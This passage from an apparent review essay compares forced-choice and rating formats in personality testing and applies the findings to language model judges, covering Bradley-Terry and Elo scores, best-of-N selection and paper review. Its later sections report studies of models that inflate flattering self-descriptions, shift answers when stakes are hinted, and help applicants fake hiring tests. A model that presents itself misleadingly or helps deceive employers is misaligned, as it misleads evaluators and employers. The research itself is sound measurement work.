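The rating-scale result from Huber and colleagues is odd because people's faked scores were only weakly related to their honest ones, with an average correlation of 0.32 on the same trait. Huber and colleagues tried to explain the result with a general factor, a single dimension that raises or lowers all 15 traits together. This factor accounted for 36% of the variation in rating-scale scores when people were honest and 61% when they faked. Removing it statistically reduced the validity of the faked rating-scale scores from 0.15 to 0.01. For the two forced-choice versions, validity dropped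 to 0.05 and 0.07.

The faked ratings predicted outcomes almost entirely through a general tendency to look like a good employee, and barely through the separate traits. In an account from HumRRO, the research organization where Huber works, Huber warns that a company that wants conscientious people may end up with "those who simply know how to appear conscientious."

One weakness of this experiment is that it measured job performance through participants' own reports of how helpful or badly behaved they were at work, so people who like to look good could score well on both the test and the outcome. Huber and colleagues also included a test of handling emotional situations, which has correct answers and is hard to fake. Faked rating-scale scores predicted performance on that test better than honest ones did, with average correlations of 0.27 and 0.16, but each average is based on only two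 correlations.

The evidence that forced choice reduces score inflation is much stronger than the evidence that it improves prediction. Better prediction matters more for language model judges, because leaderboards and training runs depend on which answers rank higher. A format that lowered every score without improving the ranking would be of little use.

### The Army's forced-choice ratings

In the studies so far, the person answering is also the person who benefits. A judge, like an officer reporting on a subordinate, evaluates someone else's work. The US Army took up forced choice for officer ratings in the 1940s. Highland and Berkshire (1951), in *A Methodological Study of Forced-Choice Performance Rating*, credit the Personnel Research Section of the Adjutant General's Office with developing the method during the Second World War.

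On a conventional form, the rater places a person on a series of scales from poor to good. Highland and Berkshire point out that the rater can tell whether each mark will help or hurt the person's total, so a lenient rater can give everyone high marks. The forced-choice form was meant to prevent this. Early Army reports described its ratings as substantially less biased and more valid than those from other methods.

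Highland and Berkshire tested the method on instructors at Air Force technical schools. They built six forced-choice forms that differed in the statements in each block and in what the rater had to choose. Raters filled them in normally and also when told to give the highest score they could. The best forms used blocks of four statements that all sounded favorable.

Two of the six forms mixed favorable and unfavorable statements in the same block, and raters could inflate scores on these quite easily. These two forms also had the lowest validity, at 0.53 and 0.56, when compared with separate rankings of the same instructors. Yet they had the highest reliability, at 0.96 and 0.97, meaning that different parts of the form gave nearly identical results. A rater who always picks the favorable statement is very consistent, which may explain the high reliability and makes consistency poor evidence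 that a rater is unbiased.

Highland and Berkshire also note that ratings of any kind are hard to check. Organizations rely on ratings mainly when they can't measure performance directly, so they seldom have anything to compare the ratings with. Several studies of schoolteachers did have a measure, how much the pupils learned, and found that supervisors' ratings had little or no relation to it. Evaluators who use language model judges for essays or advice also seldom have a direct measure to check the ratings against.

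### Bosses, peers and subordinates

Brown and colleagues provide the most detailed modern evidence on forced choice in people who rate others. Their 360-degree feedback data on 922 managers at 21 UK organizations include 4,675 assessments: 795 by bosses, 1,149 by peers, 1,857 by subordinates and 874 by the managers themselves. These were real appraisals from 2004 to 2011, and no one told the raters to distort their ratings.

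The questionnaire has 160 statements about 16 competencies, such as leadership, creativity and written communication. For each block of four statements, the rater first says how often each one applies, on a five-point scale from "hardly ever" to "nearly always," and then picks the ones that describe the manager most and least. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the rater answers "often" both for drawing accurate conclusions and for leading the team, but then picks the first as most like the manager, which shows a difference that the ratings didn't.

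The ratings on their own hardly distinguished between competencies. A manager whom subordinates rated highly on one competency tended to get high ratings on all the others, with an average correlation of 0.65 after allowing for measurement error. Even specialist knowledge and resilience, which have no obvious connection, correlated at 0.40 to 0.50. Although the raters answered 160 questions, one overall dimension was enough to describe their ratings of all 16 competencies.

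Some of this overlap could be real, since a good manager may be good at many things. To separate real overlap from bias, Brown and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each rating depends on the competency it is meant to measure and on a bias factor shared by all the statements. They allowed the competencies to correlate with one another but required the bias factor to be independent of them. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings of the average statement was explained by the competency and how much by the bias factor.

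| Who rated the manager | Competency | Common bias factor |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 30% | 25% |
| Bosses | 35% | 29% |
| Peers | 29% | 32% |
| Subordinates | 24% | 36% |

For peers and subordinates, the bias explained more than the competency that the statement was supposed to measure.

Brown and colleagues found that bias affected some statements much more than others, although they had expected a halo effect that would raise or lower all of another person's ratings by about the same amount. For bosses, the bias factor had almost five times as much influence on "Is effective in leading others" as on "Pays attention to the political process." Statements about spelling and long working hours were also among the least affected. Raters seemed to exaggerate whatever makes someone look like an ideal manager. They may have wanted to help the person, or they may have used their own idea of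 a good leader to fill gaps in what they had seen. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Because the bias affects some behaviors more than others, much of it would remain in a block that paired effective leadership with correct spelling. Brown and colleagues strongly recommend matching the behaviors in each block on desirability.

### Forced choice against statistical correction

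Brown and colleagues then scored the same assessments in three ways: from the raw ratings, from the ratings with the bias factor removed, and from the forced choices, which they scored with a model that avoids ipsative scores. For each set of scores, the table shows the correlations between raters and with the managers' results on a separate personality test.

| | Plain ratings | Corrected ratings | Forced choice |
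|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two raters of the same manager | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Agreement between two raters of the same kind, such as two peers | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Agreement between two raters of the same kind on the overall score | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Match between self-assessment and personality test | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Match between other people's assessments and personality test | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

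Forced choice beat the plain ratings on every measure. It did slightly better than the corrected ratings on agreement, and about as well on the match with personality. The personality test was itself forced-choice, which could have favored the forced-choice scores, but the corrected ratings improved just as much without that advantage.

Forced choice is easier to use than the correction once someone has built the questionnaire. The bias varies in size and shape between settings, so an organization would have to re-estimate the correction for each one. With forced choice, it can set the scoring model once and apply it to new assessments.

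Forced choice's small lead over the corrected ratings needs an explanation, because cancelling a bias should do no better than subtracting it accurately. Brown and colleagues suggest that comparing two behaviors directly makes people think more carefully, using the slow, deliberate reasoning that Daniel Kahneman distinguishes from fast, intuitive judgment. The study doesn't test this idea. If it is right, forced choice has a benefit for people that doesn't depend on matching, and that benefit may or may not carry over to a language model.

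Every rater in the study rated and ranked the same four statements in one sitting, so the two sets of answers are not independent, which weakens the comparison of formats. A rater who has just rated one statement "often" and another "seldom" may feel bound to rank the first higher, which would carry some of the rating bias into the choices. Or having to choose may have made raters more careful than usual in their ratings. The forced-choice advantage could be larger or smaller among raters who saw only one format.

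Agreement is also an imperfect sign of accuracy, because raters can share a bias. Two raters of the same manager agreed on the bias factor at 0.24, almost exactly as well as they agreed on the competencies in the plain ratings. Some managers seem to get flattering ratings from everyone who rates them.

A 360-degree rater chooses among four statements about one manager, say Mr Smith, so a general liking for him raises the appeal of all four and at least partly cancels out. A pairwise judge instead chooses between two answers, which is more like choosing between Mr Smith and a colleague, so a liking for Mr Smith would determine the choice.

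Premise 1, that forced choice reduces faking in people, holds for average scores. In comparisons of equivalent tests, forced choice reduces faking by a little under half. The reduction is smaller when a block contains an obviously better option or when the job makes one trait stand out. Forced choice could plausibly also improve predictions of how people will perform, but the experimental results conflict.

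## What relative scores leave out

A forced choice shows which option is stronger, but not how strong either one is. Psychologists first encountered this limit when scoring personality tests, and it also applies when a language model judge compares answers.

Suppose a test measures conscientiousness, extraversion and openness with ten blocks of three statements, one statement per trait. All the statements are positively keyed. In each block, the statement ranked first earns two points for its trait, the second earns one and the third earns none. Three people answer honestly and consistently:

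| | True levels, out of 10 | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 8, 7 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 1 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Cleo | 5, 9, 8 | 0, 20, 10 |

Ana and Ben get identical scores, although Ana is far higher on every trait. Cleo is more conscientious than Ben but gets the lowest possible score for conscientiousness, because Cleo's other two traits are stronger. These are ipsative scores, and everyone's total is 30. An employer using these scores to pick the most conscientious applicant would choose Ben over Cleo.

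### The arithmetic of a constant total

A fixed total makes the scores tend to correlate negatively, whatever the true relationship between the traits. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, give the size of the effect. Let k be the number of traits, v the variance of each trait's scores and c the average covariance between two traits. The variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and it must be zero because everyone has the same total:

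k × v + k × (k − 1) × c = 0

This gives c = −v ÷ (k − 1). Dividing by v turns the covariance into a correlation:

average correlation = −1 ÷ (k − 1)

The average correlation between ipsative scores is −0.5 with three equally variable traits, −0.25 with five, and about −0.03 with 30. This is why some test publishers argue that ipsative scores are acceptable when a test covers many traits.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares showed the distortion in a questionnaire for sales and customer service staff that covers 16 traits. In their study, 610 people both rated the statements and chose between them. The average correlation between traits was 0.22 in the ratings and −0.07 in the ipsative scores, as the formula predicts.

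Ipsative scores also distort predictions. Their covariances with any outside measure add up to zero, so if some traits predict success, others have to predict failure. Among 219 call center operators, ipsative scores for flexibility and persuasiveness correlated with the size of a performance bonus at −0.21 and −0.14. In the ratings, every statistically significant correlation with the bonus was positive.

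The constant total also makes it hard to separate a rater's bias from real merit. Brown and colleagues discuss an old proposal to remove the halo effect from ratings of managers by subtracting each manager's overall score. This makes the scores ipsative, but it removes general competence along with the halo.

### Recovering trait levels from choices

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, proposed keeping the choices and replacing the points. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a person's trait levels from how probable each answer would be at different levels. Their version is called Thurstonian because it assumes that people choose by Thurstone's rule. It works in five steps:

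1. Split each ranking into pairs. A full ranking of four statements contains six comparisons.
2. Assume that each statement has a value for each person, made up of the statement's average appeal (μ), the person's trait level (η) multiplied by a loading (λ), and a random part with variance ψ². The loading is the strength with which the statement reflects the trait.
3. Write down the probability that a person prefers statement i, which measures trait a, to statement k, which measures trait b. The symbol Φ stands for the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability:

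   P(i over k) = Φ[(μi − μk + λi × ηa − λk × ηb) ÷ √(ψi² + ψk²)]

4. Estimate the appeals, loadings and variances from the choices of a large group.
5. For each person, find the trait levels that best explain the choices, given how the traits are distributed in the group.

Whether this recovers a person's overall level depends on the loadings. In the earlier pair, where both statements have loadings of 0.8, people at +1 on both traits answer the same way as people at −1 on both, so no scoring method can tell them apart. If the extraversion statement is negatively keyed instead, the two groups pick the conscientious statement 97% and 3% of the time, respectively, assuming the statements are equally appealing and each has a random variance of 0.36.

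The design therefore has to supply the missing information. *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data* (Frick, Brown and Wetzel) explains that the loadings must not be multiples or weighted sums of one another, within blocks or within traits. In the paper's simulations, blocks that mixed positively and negatively keyed statements produced normative scores, and using only a few such blocks did little harm. The scores were still less precise than those from rating scales.

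*Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) also simulated tests without mixed keying, because mixed keying makes matching harder. The scores stayed partly ipsative even with 30 traits. With realistic loadings and 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for an average person was at least ±0.9 standard deviations, a range that includes 63% of the population.

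The strongest reason to doubt Thurstonian scoring comes from a study of real employees. In *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures*, Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019) used both classical and Thurstonian methods to score a commercial test with 20 matched triplets, taken by 613 people in 11 marketing and sales roles. They expected the newer Thurstonian method to predict job performance better. After corrections for measurement error and restricted range, the classical scores correlated with job performance at 0.38 on average, and the Thurstonian scores at 0.00.

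Fisher and colleagues suspect they got this result because every triplet in their test was keyed in one direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the statements in the customer service questionnaire were all positively keyed too, and there the Thurstonian scores worked better than the ipsative ones. All five of the significant correlations between the Thurstonian scores and the bonus were positive. The commercial test had only 60 statements, compared with 128 in the customer service questionnaire, which may have given the model too little information. Fisher and colleagues also suggest that relative strengths, which ipsative scores measure, may have mattered more in these jobs than absolute levels.

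### Win rates and Bradley-Terry ratings

A pairwise judge awards one win per comparison, however good or bad the answers are. If four models each face the other three on a question, there are always six wins to share, so the average win rate is 50%. The models could all improve by the same amount without any change in their win rates. Because the total number of wins is fixed, the models' win counts are also negatively correlated on average. With five models whose counts vary equally, the average correlation between two models' counts across questions is −0.25, even if all five tend to do well on the same questions.

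Evaluators often convert wins into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, use to rank texts by how biased they are. Each answer or model i has a rating θi, and the probability that i beats j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Only differences between ratings appear in the formula, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the probability of any win. Answers with true qualities of 9, 8 and 7 on this scale produce the same results as answers with qualities of 3, 2 and 1. In both sets, the best answer beats the second 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time. To get a unique solution, Haak and Schaer set the average rating to zero, which turns both sets into 1, 0 and −1.

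Elo ratings have the same limitation. They use a similar curve but change after every comparison, whereas Bradley-Terry uses all the comparisons at once. In the usual version, if one player rated 1,500 beats another rated 1,500, the winner moves to 1,516 and the loser to 1,484. The winner always gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average stays at 1,500.

Thurstonian item response theory can't recover the absolute quality of answers from a judge's comparisons. It recovers absolute levels when statements have unequal or opposite loadings, but when a judge compares answers, each answer's quality counts with the same weight. Asking which answer is worse only reverses the sign of the difference.

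### What would anchor the scale

The missing level has to come from outside the comparison, for example from a reference answer of known quality. For the bread question, a food chemist could write an answer that is just good enough to publish, and the evaluator could fix its rating at zero. An answer that beats it 73% of the time would then have a rating of 1, above the publishable standard. A single reference gives little information about answers that always beat it or always lose to it, so an evaluator would want several, spread over the range of quality.

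Another option is a fixed standard, such as a list of facts that an acceptable answer must contain. The judge can check each answer against the list separately, so all of the answers could pass or all could fail.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tried an anchor of the first kind. They had a model score machine learning papers from 1 to 10 after seeing the three most similar papers from a set with known scores. The examples made the model's scores slightly worse. They were 2.51 points too high on average, compared with 2.13 without examples, and followed the human ranking less closely. Huang and Zhou mainly blame the choice of anchors, which were all papers on which the reviewers had agreed unanimously. None scored above 8, and the average score of the three examples varied little from paper to paper.

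### When the task is to pick the best answer

The level of the scores doesn't matter in some tasks, such as best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge picks one to use. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. A 2025 version of GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and existing reference scores determined which answer was best.

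As a judge, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. When the top answers tie, the choice between them is random. Landesberg measures the judge's recovery, which is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves. A judge that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and GPT-5's was 21%.

GPT-5 then compared answers directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 chose a winner in nearly all of the 3,662 pairs that had tied on separate scores even though the reference scores favored one answer, and 78.5% of those choices were right. The separate scores had been too coarse to reflect differences that the model could detect.

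The gain may not extend to larger sets of answers. In a stricter test where the judge compared all four answers with one another, GPT-5's recovery was 68.6%, against 79.8% with separate scores. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with comparisons, at 12.3% against 26.2%. These tests were small, with 40 and 100 prompts, and GPT-5's separate scores did so much better than in the main experiment that the two experiments are hard to compare. Comparisons may also be less necessary with a newer judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 reached 69.4% recovery from separate scores alone.

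### When the task is to accept or reject

Huang and Zhou studied a decision that does depend on the level. They chose 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, to cover the whole range of reviewers' scores. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, read the abstracts, scored each paper separately, and compared papers in pairs. The researchers turned the comparisons into Elo ratings.

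Both methods ordered the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.422 for separate scores and 0.410 for Elo. But when Huang and Zhou rejected every paper with a score below 6, separate scoring caught 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, and Elo caught 66.4%. In separate scoring, the model had given 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8, so hardly any fell below 6.

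Part of comparison's large apparent advantage comes from how the researchers rescaled the ratings. An Elo rating has no natural place on a scale from 1 to 10, so they set the lowest rating to 1 and the highest to 10, and spread the rest in between. This method would give the worst paper a 1 even in a batch of excellent papers. It suited this sample because the papers ranged from very bad to very good.

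To assess how each method ranked papers separately from where it set its cutoff, Huang and Zhou then used all 11,513 scored submissions, of which reviewers had placed 59.5% below the line. They moved each method's cutoff until it also rejected 59.5%, and measured agreement with the reviewers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for separate scoring rose from 0.004 to 0.112, ahead of Elo at 0.079, and separate scoring used about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both values are poor, and neither method was more accurate than rejecting every paper.

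The new cutoff is itself a weak anchor. Setting it requires knowing in advance how many papers deserve rejection, and it would reject the same share of papers from a much better batch.

### How the two results fit together

The studies appear to disagree about whether comparison improves the ranking, and much of the difference is probably due to how widely the options varied in quality. The papers ranged from terrible to excellent, so even coarse scores put them in roughly the right order. Four competent answers to one prompt can be so close in quality that rounded scores don't show which is best. The paper scores had this problem too. Of the 232 papers, 87 tied for the highest score, so a conference couldn't have used the scores to pick its best 20.

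The reverse problem affects best-of-N selection when the user also needs to know whether the winning answer is good. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, because some prompts got better answers overall. Comparing answers to the same prompt discards this variation. The user can still choose the best of the four answers, but can't tell when all four should be rejected.

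An evaluator who needs to know both how answers rank and how good they are can have the judge score each answer separately several times and average the scores. In Landesberg's test, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge's rate of picking the best answer rose only slightly, from 48.4% to 51.4%. Averaging helped more in Huang and Zhou's test on papers. When separate scoring used as many calls to the judge as Elo, its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.396 to 0.482, above Elo's 0.410.

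## Language models answering forced-choice questionnaires about themselves

Premise 3 of the argument is that language models respond to forced-choice questions as people do. Researchers have tested this by giving models personality questionnaires written for people and varying either the question format or the incentive to look good.

### How models come to give flattering answers

Socially desirable responding means choosing answers that society approves of over accurate ones. Developers train most models to be helpful and to avoid giving offense, so we should expect those models to describe themselves as kind and reliable.

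Models give socially desirable answers about themselves even when nobody asks them to. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models from four companies a Big Five questionnaire in batches, each in a new chat. As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's scores on well-regarded traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness rose. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, the shift was larger than one standard deviation of human scores. A likely reason is that 20 questions in a row are easier to recognize as a personality test than one alone.

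Hints about the stakes also change the answers. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) measured Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in seven models. In the baseline condition, the prompt said that the answers were private and nobody would judge them. In another, it said the test was part of the selection for a job at a psychological treatment center. Most models scored lower on these traits when a good impression would help, and higher when a bad impression would. Hints about a job generally moved the scores more than hints about a court case. Openly telling the models to look bad had a much stronger effect than a hint alone.

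### Matched pairs under instructions to fake

Okada and colleagues ran the most careful test of forced choice on models. They applied the instructed-faking design from human research to three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

They first invented 50 people. For each one, they drew five trait levels at random, correlated as they are in real populations, and turned the levels into a description using words such as "a bit" or "extremely." They then gave the model this description and told it to answer as that person would. Every completed questionnaire therefore had a known correct profile, which isn't available in studies of real people.

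A computer program then built the forced-choice test by choosing 30 pairs from a pool of 98 statements. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and every trait had to appear equally often. Between 40% and 60% of the pairs had to combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one, so that the scores could reflect overall trait levels. Within those limits, the program minimized the largest gap in desirability between paired statements. That gap was 0.18 on the 9-point scale, and the average was 0.03. One pair was "Cut others to pieces" (rated 1.00 for desirability) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

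Each model answered four times as each persona. It rated the 60 statements one by one and compared them in the 30 pairs, first under instructions to be honest and then under instructions to "present yourself in the best possible light." Okada and colleagues used item response models to estimate trait levels from both formats. They then calculated an effect size for each model and trait:

effect size = (average shift from honest to faked) ÷ (standard deviation of the shifts across personas)

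Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 effect sizes for each format. All 45 shifts on the ratings were statistically significant and in the flattering direction, but only four were significant on the matched pairs. The models that shifted most on the ratings also showed the largest reductions, although some still shifted noticeably on the pairs.

This looks better than the human results, in which matched tests still let fakers raise their conscientiousness scores, but the effect sizes are on different scales. The human studies mostly divide the average shift by the spread of people's scores. Okada and colleagues divide it by the spread of the shifts, which is smaller if all the personas move by similar amounts. If honest and faked scores correlate at 0.8 and are equally spread out, an effect of 0.5 on the human scale becomes 0.79 on theirs.

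When the models answered honestly, ratings often recovered the assigned profiles more accurately than pairs did. Okada and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the estimated trait levels and the ones they had assigned. Most of the correlations for pairs were at least 0.50, which the researchers call "acceptable"; they call 0.70 and above "strong". At 0.50, the scores would put two random personas in the right order on a trait about two times in three, and at 0.70 about three times in four.

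### Gaps in the evidence from matched pairs

The experiment has no forced-choice condition with unmatched pairs, which is its main weakness as support for the argument. Models faked less when they compared matched statements than when they rated single ones, but the comparison, the matching, or both could have caused the improvement. The algebra suggests that matching caused most of it. Researchers could check by pairing the same 60 statements at random and repeating the procedure, which would take 27,000 one-digit answers from the nine models.

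The count of four out of 45 may also understate the remaining faking. With 50 personas and a correction for testing so many shifts, a shift needs an effect size of about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues advise caution about anything above 0.2, so some of the other 41 shifts could be large enough to matter.

Each persona also gave 60 ratings but only 30 paired comparisons. Fewer answers make the estimates noisier, which widens the spread of the shifts and lowers the effect size even if the average shift is unchanged. If one comparison is as informative as one rating, halving the number of answers would lower the effect size by 30% at most. That is too little to explain why the shifts were large with ratings but often close to zero with pairs.

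A more serious problem is that answers can become inaccurate even when the average shift is zero. Suppose one persona has a conscientiousness of +1 and another has −1. If a model told to impress gives both a score of 0, the shifts of −1 and +1 average to zero. The test would appear to resist faking perfectly, but its scores would no longer distinguish the two personas. This could happen here because the response scale includes "about the same," a natural answer when two statements are equally flattering. Okada and colleagues' recovery results are for honest answers, so they don't rule this out. In people, too, reducing score inflation didn't reliably improve prediction.

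The instructions also made it about as easy as possible for matching to work. Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated how desirable each statement would be for an adult in general, and the faking prompt asked for a good impression in general. Their judgments of desirability seem close to people's, since their ratings of 100 adjectives correlated with human ratings at 0.95. Applicants usually want to impress a particular employer, but the prompt didn't mention one.

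Another gap is that Okada and colleagues told the models to fake. Popa and colleagues partly fill it with evidence that models shift their answers even without being told to. It is still unknown whether matched pairs also resist these shifts.

### Models that agree with everything

A model's ratings are distorted by more than a tendency to make itself look good. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared the answers of 56 models and 20,993 people to a 300-statement personality test. The test includes opposites, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool." People who agree with the first kind of statement usually disagree with the second, and for neuroticism the correlation between the two was −0.82. Across the models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree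 more with its opposite.

Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the apparent personality variation between models, depending on the trait, to a tendency to choose one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements. The tendency was weaker in proprietary models but still present. It occurred toward both ends of the scale, so it can't be only a tendency to agree.

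Forced choice should help here, since a model can't agree with both statements in a pair. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, provide some evidence that it does. They had six models rate 120 statements and also rank them in groups of three. To be grouped together, statements had to be within two points of one another on a 10-point desirability scale, about ten times as loose as the matching by Okada and colleagues. Li and colleagues then calculated a consistency index for each format, with 1 as the maximum:

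| Model | Forced choice | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The columns measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable, although five of the six models look more consistent with forced choice. For ratings, the index compares a model's answers to positively and negatively keyed statements about the same trait. Llama's 0.33 means that, once the negative statements are reverse-scored, its two averages are 4.7 points apart on a 7-point scale, so it must have given similar answers to statements with opposite meanings.

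The forced-choice index measures how often a model keeps the same preference between two statements when their order changes. Li and colleagues showed each group of three statements in all six possible orders. A model that ranked the statements at random would score about 0.66 on average, because the index counts whichever preference was more common. On the rating index, a model that answered 4 to every statement would get a perfect 1. Neither index measures whether the answers are accurate.

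Li and colleagues also found that models scored lower on extraversion with forced choice. They consider this closer to the models' real characteristics, since a language model doesn't need parties or friends. But they had no known profiles to check this against and didn't ask the models to fake, so their results can't show whether forced choice reduces faking.

Forced choice prevents a model from agreeing with every statement, but the model may also keep choosing the statement on the left. Meyer and colleagues treat a preference for one labeled option, whatever it contains, as the same kind of bias as a preference for one end of a scale. Okada and colleagues addressed position bias by randomizing which statement appeared on the left.

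### Chatbots taking hiring tests

Other studies compare models with people who are faking their responses, because job applicants can paste a personality test into a chatbot and ask for the ideal answers.

In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper try to fake two personality tests, one that people find fairly easy to fake and one they find harder. Most of the chatbots did at least as well as people on the easy test and struggled more with the hard one. GPT-4 outscored 99.6% of students on the easy test and 91.8% on the hard one. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review of this research by the test publisher Hogrefe, links the added difficulty to the forced-choice format, which was harder for both people and chatbots.

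Those percentages understate the difference between GPT-4's results on the two tests. GPT-4 still beat nine in ten students on the hard test, but if the students' scores followed a normal curve, its lead over the average student fell by almost half, from about 2.7 standard deviations on the easy test to 1.4 on the hard one.

Phillips and Robie followed this with a study of 655 business students, using tests of integrity and conscientiousness. Akhtar, in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?*, reports that ChatGPT models again scored higher than the students, and that forced choice between phrases was harder to fake than ratings of single statements. Hogrefe adds that the models had more trouble with integrity, a less commonly discussed trait. Both accounts come from companies that sell personality tests, and Akhtar's company, Deeper Signals, uses forced choice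 in its tests.

*Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 runs of ChatGPT with 100 working adults in each of two experiments. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently do better than the adults, who may know more than students about what employers want.

There is also little sign so far that chatbots have inflated real applicants' scores. Akhtar describes a 2026 study by Dabdoub and Pool that compared scores from before and after ChatGPT's release, across more than a million applicants, and found changes close to zero. Forced choice doesn't explain this, because the study's personality test presented its items one at a time. The researchers suggest that applicants found it too much trouble to copy the items into a chatbot one by one.

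### Resisting a format and still outscoring people

Okada and colleagues compared a model's faked answers with its own honest ones and found that matched pairs stopped most of the faking they looked for. Phillips and Robie compared a chatbot's answers with people's and found that GPT-4 scored higher than most students on a forced-choice test. These results are compatible, partly because the researchers measured different things.

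Forced choice can reduce how much both people and language models gain from faking without changing which of them gains more. Suppose faking raises a student's score by 0.8 points on a rating scale and 0.4 on a forced-choice test, and raises a chatbot's by 2.0 and 0.9. Forced choice cuts the chatbot's gain by more than half, but the chatbot still gains more than the student.

The chatbots in the hiring studies also had a job description, which can make one of two matched statements look better. "Pay attention to details" and "Enjoy thinking about things" are closely matched in the test by Okada and colleagues, at 8.17 and 8.10, but an accounting firm would probably prefer the first. People exploit such cues too. In *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, forced choice failed to reduce faking when participants answered as an ideal job applicant.

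Some hiring tests may also contain poorly matched statements. In Hogrefe's example, a test of conscientiousness might pair "I want to get better marks than my fellow students" with a statement about doing just enough work to get the marks one wants. An applicant or a chatbot could easily tell which one an employer would prefer.

Finally, the chatbots had no honest answer to give, because they received only a job description and a request for ideal answers. In this they resembled the fakers in Frick's model, who ignore the truth. In the experiment by Okada and colleagues, by contrast, the prompt described a persona, and the model could use that description to choose between two equally flattering statements.

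These explanations could all be right, and the studies can't show how much each one matters. Giving models a job description along with the matched pairs and personas from Okada and colleagues would test the second explanation directly. Testing newer models would also be useful, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its successors are probably better at working out what an employer wants.

### From describing oneself to judging an answer

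The evidence for premise 3 is encouraging for questionnaires. When both options are equally flattering, a model's preference for flattering answers mostly stops affecting its average scores. But a language model judge decides which of two answers is better rather than describing itself, and good behavior on a questionnaire may not carry over to that task.

Even if a forced-choice format makes a model's description of itself more accurate, it may not improve the model's work. *The Personality Illusion: Revealing Dissociation Between Self-Reports & Behavior in LLMs* (2025) argues that what models report about themselves doesn't match what they do, and Meyer and colleagues likewise note that the two correlate only weakly. A model that describes itself as careful may therefore not work carefully.

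The two tasks also differ in whether the prompt shows which answer is right. A persona prompt might describe someone as "very" organized, and once the options are matched on desirability, the model can choose based on that description. A judge comparing the two answers about stale bread has no such description. Even if both answers were equally long, warm and confident, the judge would have to know that starch recrystallizes faster in the cold. Matching would remove a bad reason to choose answer B, but a judge that doesn't know this fact would still have no good reason to choose answer A.

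None of the questionnaire studies tests whether matching answers on a tempting feature, such as length, reduces bias in judges. A test would need answers of known quality instead of personas with known traits. A judge would score each answer separately and also compare the answers in pairs, only some of them matched on length. If matching works on judges as it seems to on questionnaires, length should no longer give either answer an advantage in the matched pairs, and the judge should pick the better answer more often.

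## Position bias in comparative judging

Position bias arises only when a judge sees more than one answer, so pointwise scoring avoids it. Matching the answers in a comparative format can't remove it.

### Order effects in pointwise scoring

Pointwise prompts also contain ordered lists. For example, a judge that uses a rubric often reads a description of each possible score before choosing one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats this as a multiple-choice question. All six judges it tested were biased toward score options in certain positions, and the order of the criteria also affected the results.

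In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. This changed between 20% and 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-4o was the least affected, and its scores moved by less than 0.3 points on average. Replacing the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals also changed scores.

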